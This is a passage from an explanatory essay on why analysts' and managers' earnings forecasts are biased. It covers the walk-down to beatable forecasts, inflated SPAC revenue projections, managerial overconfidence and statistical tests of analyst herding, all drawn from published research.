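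Analysts' forecasts were too high in a period that was unusually good for profits. Ilmanen cites work by Smolyansky showing that American earnings grew about 4% a year after inflation over the past 30 to 40 years, twice the long-run rate, because corporate tax rates and interest rates fell.

### How forecasts move from too high to too low

Forecasts of a single year's earnings also start too high, but analysts lower them as the announcement approaches. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.10 a share, then cut the forecast to $0.98 over the year. If the company reports $1.00, journalists will say it beat expectations by two cents, although it fell ten cents short of the original forecast. Researchers call this pattern the walk-down.

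Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, measured optimism in analysts' forecasts using I/B/E/S data from 1984 to 2001. For each company, they took the median of the forecasts made in each 30-day block before the annual earnings announcement. They subtracted this median from reported earnings and divided the difference by the share price to compare companies with very different earnings per share.

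Forecasts made well before the announcement were too high throughout the period. Until 1991 the typical forecast came down toward the result but stayed above it. From 1992 to 1994 it dropped below the result about two months before the announcement, and from 1995 about three months before. The last forecasts were too low by about one cent a share. Quarterly forecasts followed the same pattern. Forecasts for a fixed set of companies that existed throughout the period did too, so the change didn't come from new companies entering the database.

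The forecasts an analyst makes on a single day can be too low for one period and too high for another. I/B/E/S data for 1985 to 2018 include many cases in which an analyst forecast several periods at once, early in a company's financial year. For a share priced at $100, the average forecast was 5 cents too low for the first quarter, 3 cents too high for the second, 14 cents too high for the third and 28 cents too high for the fourth. For the whole of the next year it was $1.34 too high. The analyst had the same information for all these forecasts, and only the horizon differed.

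Analysts' last forecasts before results still tend to be too low. About 82% of S&P 500 companies had beaten analysts' earnings forecasts for the third quarter of 2025, compared with a usual 73%, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *3Q25 US earnings update* (2025). If the last forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, about half of the companies would beat them. So a company that beats expectations by a little has done little more than companies usually do.

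### Why would managers want low forecasts?

Share prices tend to fall more when a company misses the forecast than they rise when it beats the forecast by the same amount. Managers can therefore gain by hinting to analysts that the analysts' forecasts are too high. Richardson and colleagues argue that the gain is greatest for managers who are about to sell shares, and that three changes around 1990 increased it. Companies began to pay managers much more in stock options. Many also banned managers from trading in the weeks before an announcement, so sales clustered just after it. And from May 1991 a new rule let managers sell shares as soon as they exercised their options, instead of waiting six months.

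To test this, the researchers compared companies whose insiders were net sellers of shares after the announcement with companies whose insiders were not. The final forecast was too low in 66% of cases in the first group and 54% in the second. Insiders might have sold only because good news had raised the price, so the researchers also counted forecasts that started the quarter too high and ended it too low. This happened in 27% of cases with insider selling and 21% without. The differences are moderate, and the evidence for a cause is indirect because nobody recorded what managers said to analysts.

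If managers steer analysts' forecasts to suit their trades, those who want a low share price, such as managers of a company about to buy back its own shares, should guide analysts too high and then miss the forecast. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) added this reverse case to the theory. It makes the theory easier to test, because general caution among analysts would not produce forecasts that are too high.

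### Why are the early forecasts too high?

Brokerage firms have a motive for optimism. Favorable forecasts encourage clients to buy shares, which earns commissions, and please companies that might hire the firm's investment bankers. A 1998 *Business Week* article quoted by Richardson and colleagues reported that a brokerage earned about five cents a share in commission from institutional investors but 15 to 20 times as much on a new share issue. Ten large brokerages later paid $1.4 billion to settle charges that banking business had influenced their research.

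Chan and colleagues report that, around 2000, analysts forecast long-term growth of about 18% for American companies and 11% for foreign companies of similar size. Analysts were generally thought to have closer links to bankers in America, but the difference in forecasts is weak evidence that these links caused optimism, because America also had more technology companies. McKinsey found that optimism persisted after the new rules, which suggests that banking fees were not the whole cause, although the rules did not stop brokerages from earning commissions.

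Analysts also depend on managers for information. According to Richardson and colleagues, the business press has reported cases of managers who stopped returning the calls of analysts who wrote unfavourable forecasts. The wish to keep access can explain both halves of the walk-down, since managers like high forecasts early in the year and beatable ones at the end. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts followed this pattern were more accurate than others and less likely to lose their jobs. They interpret the pattern as bias that analysts accept in exchange for access. The cause could also run the other way, if analysts who already have good access hear late hints from managers that make their forecasts both accurate and slightly low.

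Published forecasts can be too optimistic on average even if every analyst is honest. Suppose five analysts privately expect a company to grow by 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, and the average, 10%, is correct. If the two most pessimistic analysts decide that the company isn't worth following and publish nothing, the average published forecast is 14%. McNichols and O'Brien described this kind of selection in 1997. Rules against conflicts of interest would not remove the bias, because the analysts who publish are giving their real opinions. It should be largest where analysts disagree most, which may be one reason forecasts for fast-growing companies are so far off.

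The remaining explanation is that analysts extrapolate. In the three years before companies entered the highest tenth, their earnings per share rose by 56% on average, and analysts raised their long-term forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues tested whether analysts raise forecasts too much by comparing the revisions with later errors. If analysts used news correctly, their revisions would not predict those errors. But when analysts had raised a long-term forecast by 10 points over three years, growth over the next five years fell short of the forecast by about 3 points more than usual.

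Chance could explain part of that result. If a forecast happens to be too high, both the revision and the later shortfall will look large, even if nobody has overreacted. But chance would not explain why the highest forecasts follow years of fast growth.

To measure the overreaction, Bordalo and colleagues modelled an analyst who tries to separate lasting changes in a company's earnings from temporary ones. In simplified form,

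new estimate = old estimate + K × (1 + θ) × surprise

K is the share of an earnings surprise that the analyst should treat as lasting, and θ measures overreaction, with 0 meaning that the analyst reacts correctly. The researchers estimated K at about 0.76 and θ at 0.9. When earnings are 10% above expectations, an analyst should therefore treat about 7.6 of those 10 percentage points as lasting, but the typical analyst acts as if 14.4 points were lasting, which is more than the whole surprise.

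The model explains only part of the optimism. In simulations, companies in the highest tenth had average forecasts of 22.5% and growth of 9.8%, a gap of 12.7 points, compared with an actual gap of 28 points. The model also predicts that forecasts for the lowest tenth will be too low, but they were too high. Bordalo and colleagues point out that analysts are too optimistic about companies of every kind, which overreaction to news can't produce. Overreaction therefore explains well why forecasts are too far apart, but incentives and selection better explain why they are too high on average.

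Analysts may also adjust their forecasts to fit the share price. Lamont gives the example of South Korea, where share prices tripled in a year and analysts' earnings forecasts rose even faster. The forecasts may have pushed up the prices, or analysts may have raised their forecasts to justify prices that had already risen.

### Could the bias be an artefact?

Some researchers have argued that analysts look biased only because of how others measure their errors. In most years a few companies report disastrous earnings, which can dominate the average error. If eight of ten companies beat their forecasts by one cent and the other two miss by 20 cents, the median forecast is one cent too low, but the average forecast is 3.2 cents too high.

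LeCompte, in *Financial Analysts 25% Optimistic?*, summarizes Andrew Stotz's study of 7,434 companies in 70 countries from 2003 to 2014. Forecasts made 12 months ahead were 25.3% too high on average, but the median error was only 3.3%. Companies whose earnings fell accounted for most of the difference. Similarly, *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) reports that about 460,000 forecasts of American companies' annual earnings from 2012 to 2019 were too high on average, but most were close to the result and a small number missed by a lot.

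In 2003 Gu and Wu argued that analysts may aim at the median on purpose. Suppose a company's earnings per share are equally likely to be −$1.00, $0.95, $1.00, $1.05 or $1.10. The median is $1.00 and the mean is $0.62. An analyst who wants to minimize the average size of the miss, whether high or low, should forecast $1.00, which misses by 44 cents on average, while a forecast of $0.62 misses by 65 cents. But over many such companies, forecasts of $1.00 will be 38 cents too high on average, so a researcher who looks only at that average will conclude that the analyst is too optimistic. In a related argument, Basu and Markov pointed out in 2004 that most tests of whether analysts use information well assume that analysts try to minimize squared errors, and that the evidence against analysts is much weaker if they try to minimize absolute errors instead.

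Abarbanell and Lehavy, also in 2003, emphasized the companies' accounts. A company that is going to have a bad year anyway may write off old factories and failed acquisitions at the same time, so that later years look better. Analysts can seldom predict when this will happen, so a few large write-offs can make the average forecast look too optimistic even if the ordinary forecasts are fine.

These objections explain much of the average error in one-year forecasts, but the error still matters. Someone who owns all ten companies in the example loses money on the two disasters, and a valuation based on the analysts' forecasts will be too high. Write-offs are hard to predict for one company but quite regular across thousands, so a forecast based on a reference class can allow for them even when an analyst can't.

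The objections largely do not apply to the walk-down because Richardson and colleagues used medians. If analysts aimed at the median, the median error would be close to zero at every horizon. Instead, the median forecast was clearly too high early in the year and, from the 1990s, slightly too low at the end.

The objections hardly affect the evidence on long-term growth forecasts. Chan and colleagues compared median forecasts with median results, so a few disasters could not have produced the gap between them. Five-year earnings growth is also not skewed downward. In their data on all surviving companies with positive starting earnings, the median was 10.5% a year, the 2nd percentile was about 41 points lower and the 98th about 52 points higher. An analyst who forecast the median would therefore not look too optimistic.

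Analysts usually leave out one-off charges that companies' reported earnings include, which could still distort the comparison. Sales provide a check, because these charges don't affect them. In the group with the highest forecasts, median sales grew 9.9% a year over five years, almost the same as earnings. For earnings to grow at the forecast 22.4% on those sales, the typical company would have had to increase its profit margin by about 70%, for example from 10% to 17%.

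## Are managers' own forecasts any better?

Managers know more about their company than any analyst does, but whether they forecast its results better depends on the purpose of the forecast. Public guidance for the coming year tends to be close to the actual result and slightly low. Projections that help a company raise money are usually far too high, especially for distant years. In confidential surveys, managers of established firms make forecasts that are about right on average, but they are much too sure of them.

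### Guidance for the coming year

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share with analysts' forecasts. Analysts were more accurate about companies whose results rise and fall with the economy or with energy costs, while managers were more accurate when results depended on their own decisions. For example, a brokerage may understand the oil price better than an airline's finance director, but the finance director knows first that the airline is about to ground some of its planes.

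Managers' forecasts become more accurate relative to analysts' in recessions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021). This seems to contradict Hutton and colleagues, but an analyst can see a recession coming and still not know which customers will cancel their orders. Share prices didn't bounce back in the weeks after managers forecast bad news, which suggests investors had not overreacted.

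Guidance can also be accurate for reasons other than foresight. Trueman et al., in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts*, note that managers' forecasts are often at least as accurate as analysts' later forecasts, even though those analysts could have read what the managers said. One likely reason is that managers partly control the result. They can influence both analysts' forecasts, through guidance, and reported earnings, through accounting choices (Bradshaw et al., 2010). If a manager has guided to $1.00 a share and the company is heading for $0.98, postponing some advertising or setting aside less for unpaid bills may make up the difference. Sales forecasts are a better test of foresight because sales are harder to adjust.

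Managers issue guidance partly to shape investors' expectations and to avoid lawsuits, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016). Both aims favour a low figure, since missing the forecast can lead to a lawsuit as well as a fall in the share price. When analysts follow such guidance, their last forecasts are slightly too low, as in the walk-down.

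A low forecast can still be useful if it is always low by the same amount. Suppose one company always reports three cents more than its guidance, and another reports sometimes two cents more and sometimes two cents less. The second company's guidance is more accurate, but a reader who adds three cents to the first company's guidance gets the exact result. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) argue for this reason that accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful guidance is.

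### Projections that raise money

American public companies have some legal protection when their forecasts go wrong, provided they add suitable warnings and do not knowingly lie. The 1995 law that grants this protection excludes companies going public through an ordinary initial public offering (IPO), so these companies rarely publish forecasts. For years, companies assumed they could get the protection by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private company to merge with, usually within two years.

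Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, explain why both sides of a SPAC merger have reason to want high projections. The sponsor, who sets up the SPAC, usually receives a fifth of its shares but profits from them only if a merger goes through. The private company wants a high price, and investors often have little past performance to judge the company by.

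*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that 80% of companies merging with SPACs over two decades gave projections, which reached nearly four years ahead on average. Companies met only 35% of the 152 revenue forecasts that could be checked against results. They met 42% of the 102 forecasts for one year ahead, 21% of the 39 for two years and one of the ten for three years, and missed the only forecast for four years.

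The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* divides the forecasts into four equal groups by projected growth. The shortfall is the gap between forecast and actual revenue, as a share of the forecast.

| Projected growth | Forecasts met | Mean shortfall | Median shortfall | Missed by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 47% | 5% | 1% | 11% |
| Second | 34% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
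| Third | 37% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Highest quarter | 18% | 34% | 20% | 40% |

The managers' forecasts were 14% too high on average, whereas unbiased forecasts of the mean would have errors that average zero. Most of the excess came from the companies that projected the fastest growth. Companies met 35% of the forecasts, but that doesn't prove optimism by itself, because growth rates are skewed and most companies fall short of the mean.

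Most of the projections covered years that had not yet ended, so Blankespoor and colleagues also compared them with the record of similar firms. The companies projected average revenue growth of 116% a year. Recent IPO firms had grown by 41% and a matched sample of public firms by 36%. The average projection for one year ahead was at the 86th percentile of the IPO firms' growth, and the average for five years ahead was at the 97th.

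As usual with growth rates, tiny companies inflate the averages. The median projection was 48% and the median growth of IPO firms was 24%, so the typical projection was about twice the base rate rather than three times. Survivorship has the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller. The researchers had included only matched firms that survived for as many years as the projection covered, and without that rule the matched firms' average growth was 32%.

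Growth rates can't be calculated for companies that start with no sales, so the researchers compared their sales in dollars. The 33 such companies with five-year projections expected average sales of about $2.1 billion. IPO firms that had also started with no sales averaged $43 million after five years, with a median of $1 million. Many of those IPO firms were probably drug developers, which can take a decade to sell anything, so they are an imperfect comparison for a maker of electric vehicles. Even so, a difference in industry is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

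After the merger, the long projections mostly stopped. Only 38% of the companies gave any guidance the next year, and it extended about seven months ahead on average, much like the guidance of other listed firms. The companies' ability to forecast four years ahead had not improved just before the merger, so they more likely made the long projections to win approval.

The space companies that listed through SPACs fell further short of their projections over time. Planet met an early projection and Terran Orbital came within 2% of its own, but SpaceNews reported that by autumn 2023 all of these companies were on course for less 2023 revenue than they had projected two years earlier. Rocket Lab had projected $267 million. It had taken in $117 million by midyear and expected about $67 million in the third quarter, so it would have needed about $83 million in the fourth to meet its projection.

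### Could investors have known?

Dambra and colleagues studied 373 deals with multi-year projections and found median projected growth of 39% a year. Companies that projected faster growth tended to miss their first-year forecast by more. Their shares also did worse over the following year, although individual investors had bought more of them when the merger was announced.

However, when the researchers took account of the company's sales before the merger, the link with missed forecasts disappeared, though the link with poor share returns remained. Companies that projected very fast growth often had hardly any sales, and a reader who knew only the starting sales could have predicted much of the shortfall. This is a reason to choose a reference class by size.

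The gap between the projections and recent results was also large. *SPACs at VC's Gate* (Stanford and Wilkins, 2026) reports median revenue of $11.1 million and median growth below 6% among venture-backed companies outside health care that listed through SPACs in 2021.

In 2024 the American securities regulator, the SEC, ended the legal protection for SPAC projections and required companies to disclose the assumptions behind them. SPACs have since returned in large numbers. Stanford and Wilkins count 123 SPACs that raised money in 2025 and more than 50 in the first quarter of 2026. Most had not completed a merger by May 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the new rules have made projections more accurate.

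The new rules may also have drawbacks. In *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Yuchi Yao argues that detailed plans help experienced investors spot weak companies, even though they mislead others. In Yao's simulation, removing the legal protection blocks 115 poor deals and spares less experienced investors about $5.75 billion in losses, but it lowers the value of private companies by about $9.8 billion because they lose an easier way to raise money. These totals depend on the model's assumptions about how investors learn. Yao would keep the projections but require companies to publish their main assumptions and a pessimistic scenario. A projection's percentile among similar firms would fit well in that disclosure.

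Start-ups' forecasts change with horizon in a similar way. *Biases in multi-year management financial forecasts* (Armstrong, Davila and colleagues, 2007) examines one- to five-year forecasts by American companies backed by venture capital. Revenue forecasts were slightly too low for one year ahead and far too high for five. Expense forecasts followed the same pattern, presumably because companies that fell short of their planned size didn't need the planned staff. Errors were larger at companies whose assets were intangible or hard to verify. A likely reason for the switch from caution to optimism is that investors soon hold managers to next year's figure, while the five-year figure helps set the price of the shares they are selling.

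Collewaert, in *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders*, reports that entrepreneurs overestimated next year's revenue by 22% on average in forecasts for their investors. Founders overestimated by 15% and other managers by 27%. An investor who divides every forecast by 1.22 would therefore make a typical founder's forecast about 6% too low and leave a typical non-founder's about 4% too high.

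### What managers say in confidence

A confidential survey removes most of managers' reasons to mislead investors, so the remaining errors are more likely to reflect what managers believe. Surveys can also ask for a range, which shows how sure managers are.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examines more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the next year, made between 2001 and 2011 by American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers. Along with a forecast, each executive gave a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so 36% of the time overall and 59% of the time in the calmest quarters.

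The executives' ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. The middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a wider range. An executive who had copied the historical range would have done far better.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. All the executives in one quarter were forecasting the same return, so the survey covers only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. They were also forecasting the stock market, which no finance chief controls. However, Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects.

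The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta with two universities, asks managers about their own companies. Each manager gives five possible rates of sales growth over the next four quarters and a probability for each. In a simpler example with three rates, a manager might give a 25% probability to no growth, 50% to 4% growth and 25% to 8% growth. The forecast is the probability-weighted average, 4%, and the manager expects to miss it by an average of two percentage points.

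Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, compared managers' answers to the survey with later sales. On average, their forecasts were if anything slightly low. But managers were overconfident about their accuracy, since their answers implied an average miss of about 4 points and the actual average was about 18. Managers of public and private companies were similarly overconfident, so stock market pressure is an unlikely cause.

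Smaller businesses forecast much worse. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) studied 6,594 American firms, half of them with two employees or fewer, that forecast their revenue for the next three months through a payments company. The researchers checked each forecast against the payments record and paid a reward for those within 10% of the outcome. Only 18% of the 18,060 forecasts were that close, although owners had put their chance at about 63%. On average, forecasts were too high by about 16% of the midpoint between forecast and outcome. In 39% of cases, sales fell outside the range between the owner's lowest and highest scenarios.

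Repeating last quarter's sales would have won the reward about two percentage points more often. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty*, which used census data on American manufacturing plants, found that plant managers' forecasts predicted outcomes better than statistical models of past results did, though the managers' ranges were also far too narrow. A factory with production plans and a forecasting system is very different from a two-person shop.

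Bloom and colleagues tested several remedies by assigning them at random. A reward of $400 cut average optimism by about three-quarters, so owners seem able to restrain their optimism when money is at stake. But the reward raised the chance of winning by only about 3.6 percentage points, because the average bias accounts for only about 3% of the mean squared error. Asking owners to look up their recent sales raised the chance by two points. Training made no difference, and no remedy improved the forecasts in later rounds.

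Some firms tended to forecast too high and others too low. Among firms that forecast at least eight times, a firm's average error ranged from 37% too low at the 10th percentile to 51% too high at the 90th. These lasting differences between firms accounted for 30% of the variation in errors, though perhaps a third of that would arise by chance with so few forecasts per firm. A firm that had forecast too high once tended to do so again, so its past errors help predict the next one.

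Researchers disagree about whether managers overreact or underreact to recent news. Barrero found that managers expected current growth to last too long, and overestimated the next year's growth by an extra 0.2 points for each point of current growth. Ma, Ropele and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, found that Italian managers' errors tended to repeat from year to year, and interpreted this as reacting too slowly to news. Bloom and colleagues' results also suggest that managers react too slowly. A tester should therefore measure the direction of the error on similar managers rather than assume it.

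### Where a comparison with similar firms helps most

Comparison with similar firms helps most with long-range projections, because they are the least accurate and are usually too high. The OpenAI and Oracle projections discussed earlier are long-range. An investor can also find a projection's percentile on the day it appears, years before the result. Some extreme projections do come true, including 18% of those in the group with the highest projected growth.

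Comparing guidance with other firms' growth helps little, because managers often give guidance when part of the period is over. The company's own past guidance is the more useful reference class, because its record shows how far and in which direction results usually differed from guidance.

Comparing a manager's survey forecast with the record of similar managers should mainly change the forecast's range. If a manager expects 5% growth, give or take 4 points, and similar managers have missed by 18 points on average, the 5% can stay but the range should be several times wider. The new range should be based on the spread of similar managers' past errors, because the spread of growth rates among similar firms ignores whatever the manager knows about the company and would usually be too wide.

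## Do analysts copy one another?

Some analysts copy one another, but the most careful tests show that analysts on average place their earnings forecasts further from the consensus than their own information justifies. Copying is easier to find in their recommendations to buy or sell shares.

Herding means giving other analysts' forecasts more weight than they deserve, given one's own information. An analyst can use the consensus without herding, because it contains other people's research and ignoring it would usually make the forecast worse.

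Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, express this as a formula. If c is the consensus and y is the figure that the analyst's own research suggests, then

best forecast = h × y + (1 − h) × c

The weight h depends on how reliable the research is compared with the consensus. If they are equally reliable, h is 0.5. The analyst may publish a forecast that uses a different weight, k. The analyst is herding if k is below h and exaggerating, which researchers call anti-herding, if k is above h.

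Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share, and two analysts each do research that points to $1.20. Analyst A's research is rough and should get a weight of 25%, so A's best forecast is $1.05. Analyst B has talked to the company's suppliers, and B's research should get a weight of 75%, so B's best forecast is $1.15. A publishes $1.05. B is nervous about standing out and publishes $1.10, which gives the research a weight of only 50%. B is herding because B published a number closer to the consensus than B's own best forecast. A isn't herding, although A's forecast is closer to the consensus than B's.

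If the company announces that it expects to earn $1.10 and both analysts believe it, both will publish $1.10 without either copying the other. In Emory Business' *Analysts Might Herd but Don't Trample Investors* (2011), the finance professor Narasimhan Jegadeesh likewise distinguishes analysts who react alike to the same earnings announcement from analysts who imitate others because it benefits them.

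### Why a narrow range doesn't prove herding

In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud studied forecasts for American, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The typical forecast error was three to ten times as large as the spread between analysts' forecasts. They concluded that only copying could explain this, because analysts working independently with such poor information should disagree with each other about as much as they miss the result.

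Analysts' forecasts can be much closer to one another than to the actual result even if no analyst copies another. Their errors aren't independent, because much of the error comes from events after the forecast, such as a strike or a fall in the oil price, that push every analyst's error the same way. Suppose analysts' forecasts scatter around a common estimate with a standard deviation of 2 cents, and later events move the result with a standard deviation of 10 cents. Even with no copying, the typical error is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2 cents, five times the spread between analysts.

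Guedj and Bouchaud also found that the spread narrowed as the earnings announcement approached. Copying could cause this, but so could quarterly results and hints from managers, which reach all the analysts.

Analysts can also agree because they lack news. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that analysts disagree most when some have newer information than others. Once everyone's information is old, their forecasts move toward the same long-run average, even though the company's current position may be very uncertain.

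Among S&P 500 companies, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between the spread of forecasts and the size of the error. Wide disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the forecasts in their data missed even when analysts hardly differed, so close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Distance from the consensus is no better a measure of herding, as analysts A and B show. A forecast may be far from the consensus because the analyst knows more or is exaggerating. In Chen and Jiang's American data, analysts whose forecasts would more often have moved the consensus in the right direction also tended to be further from it.

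### Careers can reward conformity or boldness

An analyst may feel safer being wrong along with everyone else. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) describes Brett Trueman's 1994 model, in which analysts try to look skilled by publishing forecasts closer to the consensus than their information suggests, and the weakest forecasters do this most. If able analysts tend to reach similar figures, a weak analyst can pass for an able one by publishing a figure close to theirs.

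Job security gives new analysts a reason to be cautious. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts and, among analysts of equal accuracy, for bold ones.

A 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole predicts instead that newcomers exaggerate how much their opinions differ from the consensus. Able people's opinions tend to differ more from it, so exaggerating can make a newcomer look talented. Later, with a reputation to protect, the same person becomes cautious. Chen and Jiang's data fit the job-loss evidence better than this model, since analysts stayed closer to the efficient weights early in their careers.

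Standing out can also pay directly, because a forecast far from the consensus produces more trading and so more commission. Chen and Jiang found that analysts put too much weight on their own research, and more so when they followed heavily traded shares.

Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. An analyst with good news therefore has less reason to stay close to the consensus than one with bad news.

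### Are bold forecasts better?

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, called a forecast bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and herding otherwise. If an analyst's last forecast was $1.05 and the consensus is $1.00, a new forecast of $1.10 or $0.97 is bold and one of $1.02 is herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries.

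Clement and Tse also found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, which suggests that bold analysts usually had real information. However, the labels don't measure motive. If an analyst forecasting $1.20 hears bad news and cuts the forecast to $1.10 while the consensus is $1.00, the new forecast counts as herding even if the news justifies $1.10.

The result also doesn't mean that analysts should be bolder, because a forecast can be more accurate than the consensus and still be too far from it. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst's best forecast is $1.15, but the analyst publishes $1.20. If the company earns $1.15, the published forecast misses by 5 cents, while a copy of the consensus would have missed by 15.

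Some bold forecasts reflect false confidence. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Overprecise forecasts*, examined forecasts with more decimal places than most other analysts used for the same company, such as $1.234 when the others give whole cents. These made up about 5% of forecasts and were bolder than average but less accurate. The link between boldness and accuracy was also weaker among them. Analysts with two years' experience made such forecasts 6.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those with 23 years.

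### Do analysts move toward the consensus?

One test for herding is whether analysts who change their minds move toward the consensus more often than by chance. Ivo Welch ran this test in 2000 on stock recommendations, not earnings forecasts. According to Naujoks and colleagues, he found that the consensus influenced analysts' revisions, and that each revision influenced those of the next two analysts. Chen and Jiang add that the herding was strongest when the consensus was too optimistic, which makes it harder to explain as learning from better-informed colleagues.

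Tests of whether analysts copy one another need a careful baseline. An analyst who already gives a share the highest rating can change it only by lowering it, and that will usually be a move toward the consensus. Analysts who respond separately to the same news will also seem to follow one another.

*Do Analysts Herd?*, by Jegadeesh and Kim, finds that share prices react more strongly to analysts' revisions away from the consensus than to revisions toward it. This would happen if investors believed that analysts tend to herd, and so gave more weight to those who broke with the consensus. It could also happen if analysts broke with the consensus only when they had important news, which would move the price anyway.

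Recommendations are hard to test further because no later figure shows what the right rating was. Earnings forecasts do have such a figure.

### Does the result land beyond the forecast?

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that compares forecasts with reported earnings. If a forecast above the consensus is the analyst's honest best estimate, earnings should exceed the forecast about half the time. If the analyst has herded, the forecast is too close to the consensus, so earnings should exceed the forecast more than half the time. If the analyst has exaggerated the difference from the consensus, earnings should fall short of the forecast more than half the time.

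The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the consensus just before each forecast, leaving out the analyst's own earlier forecasts.
2. Separate the forecasts above the consensus from those below it.
3. Find the share of the higher forecasts that turned out too high, and the share of the lower forecasts that turned out too low.
4. Average the two shares. The average, S, is 0.5 for honest forecasts, lower for herding and higher for exaggeration.

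Shared information doesn't distort S, because an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low no matter how many analysts make it. Averaging the two shares also accounts for shocks that hit every company, as Naujoks and colleagues show by applying the test to 77,279 forecasts of annual earnings in Germany from 1994 to 2005.

| German forecasts | Above consensus: too high | Below consensus: too low | S |
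|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 61.7% | 54.9% | 0.583 |
| 1998 | 86.0% | 18.5% | 0.523 |
| 2004 | 47.1% | 72.8% | 0.599 |
| Last analyst to forecast | 54.0% | 50.8% | 0.524 |

In 1998, 83% of all forecasts were too high. Taken alone, the forecasts above the consensus would suggest extreme exaggeration, and those below it would suggest heavy herding. These distortions largely cancel out in the average, but they also pull S toward 0.5, so the true exaggeration in 1998 was probably larger than the S of 0.523 suggests.

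S was above 0.5 in every year. Bernhardt and colleagues had found the same in America, where analysts' forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. S measures how often forecasts went too far, but an S of 0.583 doesn't mean that 58% of forecasts were exaggerated, because a small exaggeration in all of them could produce the same figure as a large one in a few.

Chen and Jiang measured how much weight analysts give their own research. They took 1.4 million American forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1985 to 2001 and compared each forecast's error with its distance from the consensus. If analysts used the right weights, the distance would not help to predict the error. For every extra 10 cents from the consensus, however, the forecast overshot by another 1.9 cents, a slope of 0.19. In their model the slope equals 1 − h/k, where h is the weight that analysts'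 own research deserved and k is the weight they gave it, so they gave it about 23% too much. Naujoks and colleagues report that Eric Zitzewitz reached a similar conclusion in 2001, using American forecasts from 1993 to 1999.

One reason for caution about these results is that managers can adjust reported earnings to meet the consensus. If they do, reported earnings will cluster near it, and even an honest forecast some way from the consensus will seem to have gone too far. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can mislead when earnings respond to forecasts.

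Analysts may also exaggerate without meaning to. Their mistakes push some forecasts away from the consensus, and those forecasts tend to overshoot. Overconfidence has the same effect. Chen and Jiang tried to separate the motives by comparing analysts with similar past records. The less able analysts overweighted their own research more, which suggests that they knew they were less able and were taking risks to appear skilled. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer ability from the forecasts themselves.

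### How both findings can hold

The same analysts may exaggerate good news and play down bad news. Chen and Jiang found that forecasts above the consensus were too high 67.4% of the time, while forecasts below it were too low only 41.2% of the time. The average of the two, which is the measure Bernhardt and colleagues use, is 54.3%. That is above 50%, so it indicates exaggeration overall. But forecasts below the consensus usually hadn't moved far enough from it, which is the pattern herding produces. We would expect this difference from the career evidence if brokerages reward optimism. The general optimism of forecasts also contributes, since it makes high forecasts too high more often and low forecasts too low less often.

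An overall S can also hide a mix of analyst types. If 70% of forecasts come from exaggerators with an S of 0.65 and 30% from herders with an S of 0.42, the overall S is 0.581, almost the German figure. Weibels found such a mix in analysts' price targets (forecasts of share prices) in *A Taxonomy of Analyst Forecasting Behavior*, which compared the targets with a range of returns predicted by a machine-learning model. Some analysts stayed close to the model's predictions, some moved toward the consensus and others deviated aggressively. Herding was more common when returns were uncertain and analysts' careers were at risk, and it was associated with lower accuracy.

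Timing matters as well. For the last German analyst to forecast each company's earnings, S was only slightly above 0.5. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* (Clements, 2015) applied the same test to forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and found exaggeration at every horizon except the shortest, where forecasters herded. One possible explanation is that early forecasters can claim special knowledge, but being the only one who is wrong just before the result is embarrassing. The German data don't fully support this explanation, because S was 0.584 for all forecasts made in the last three months, about the same as for the whole sample.

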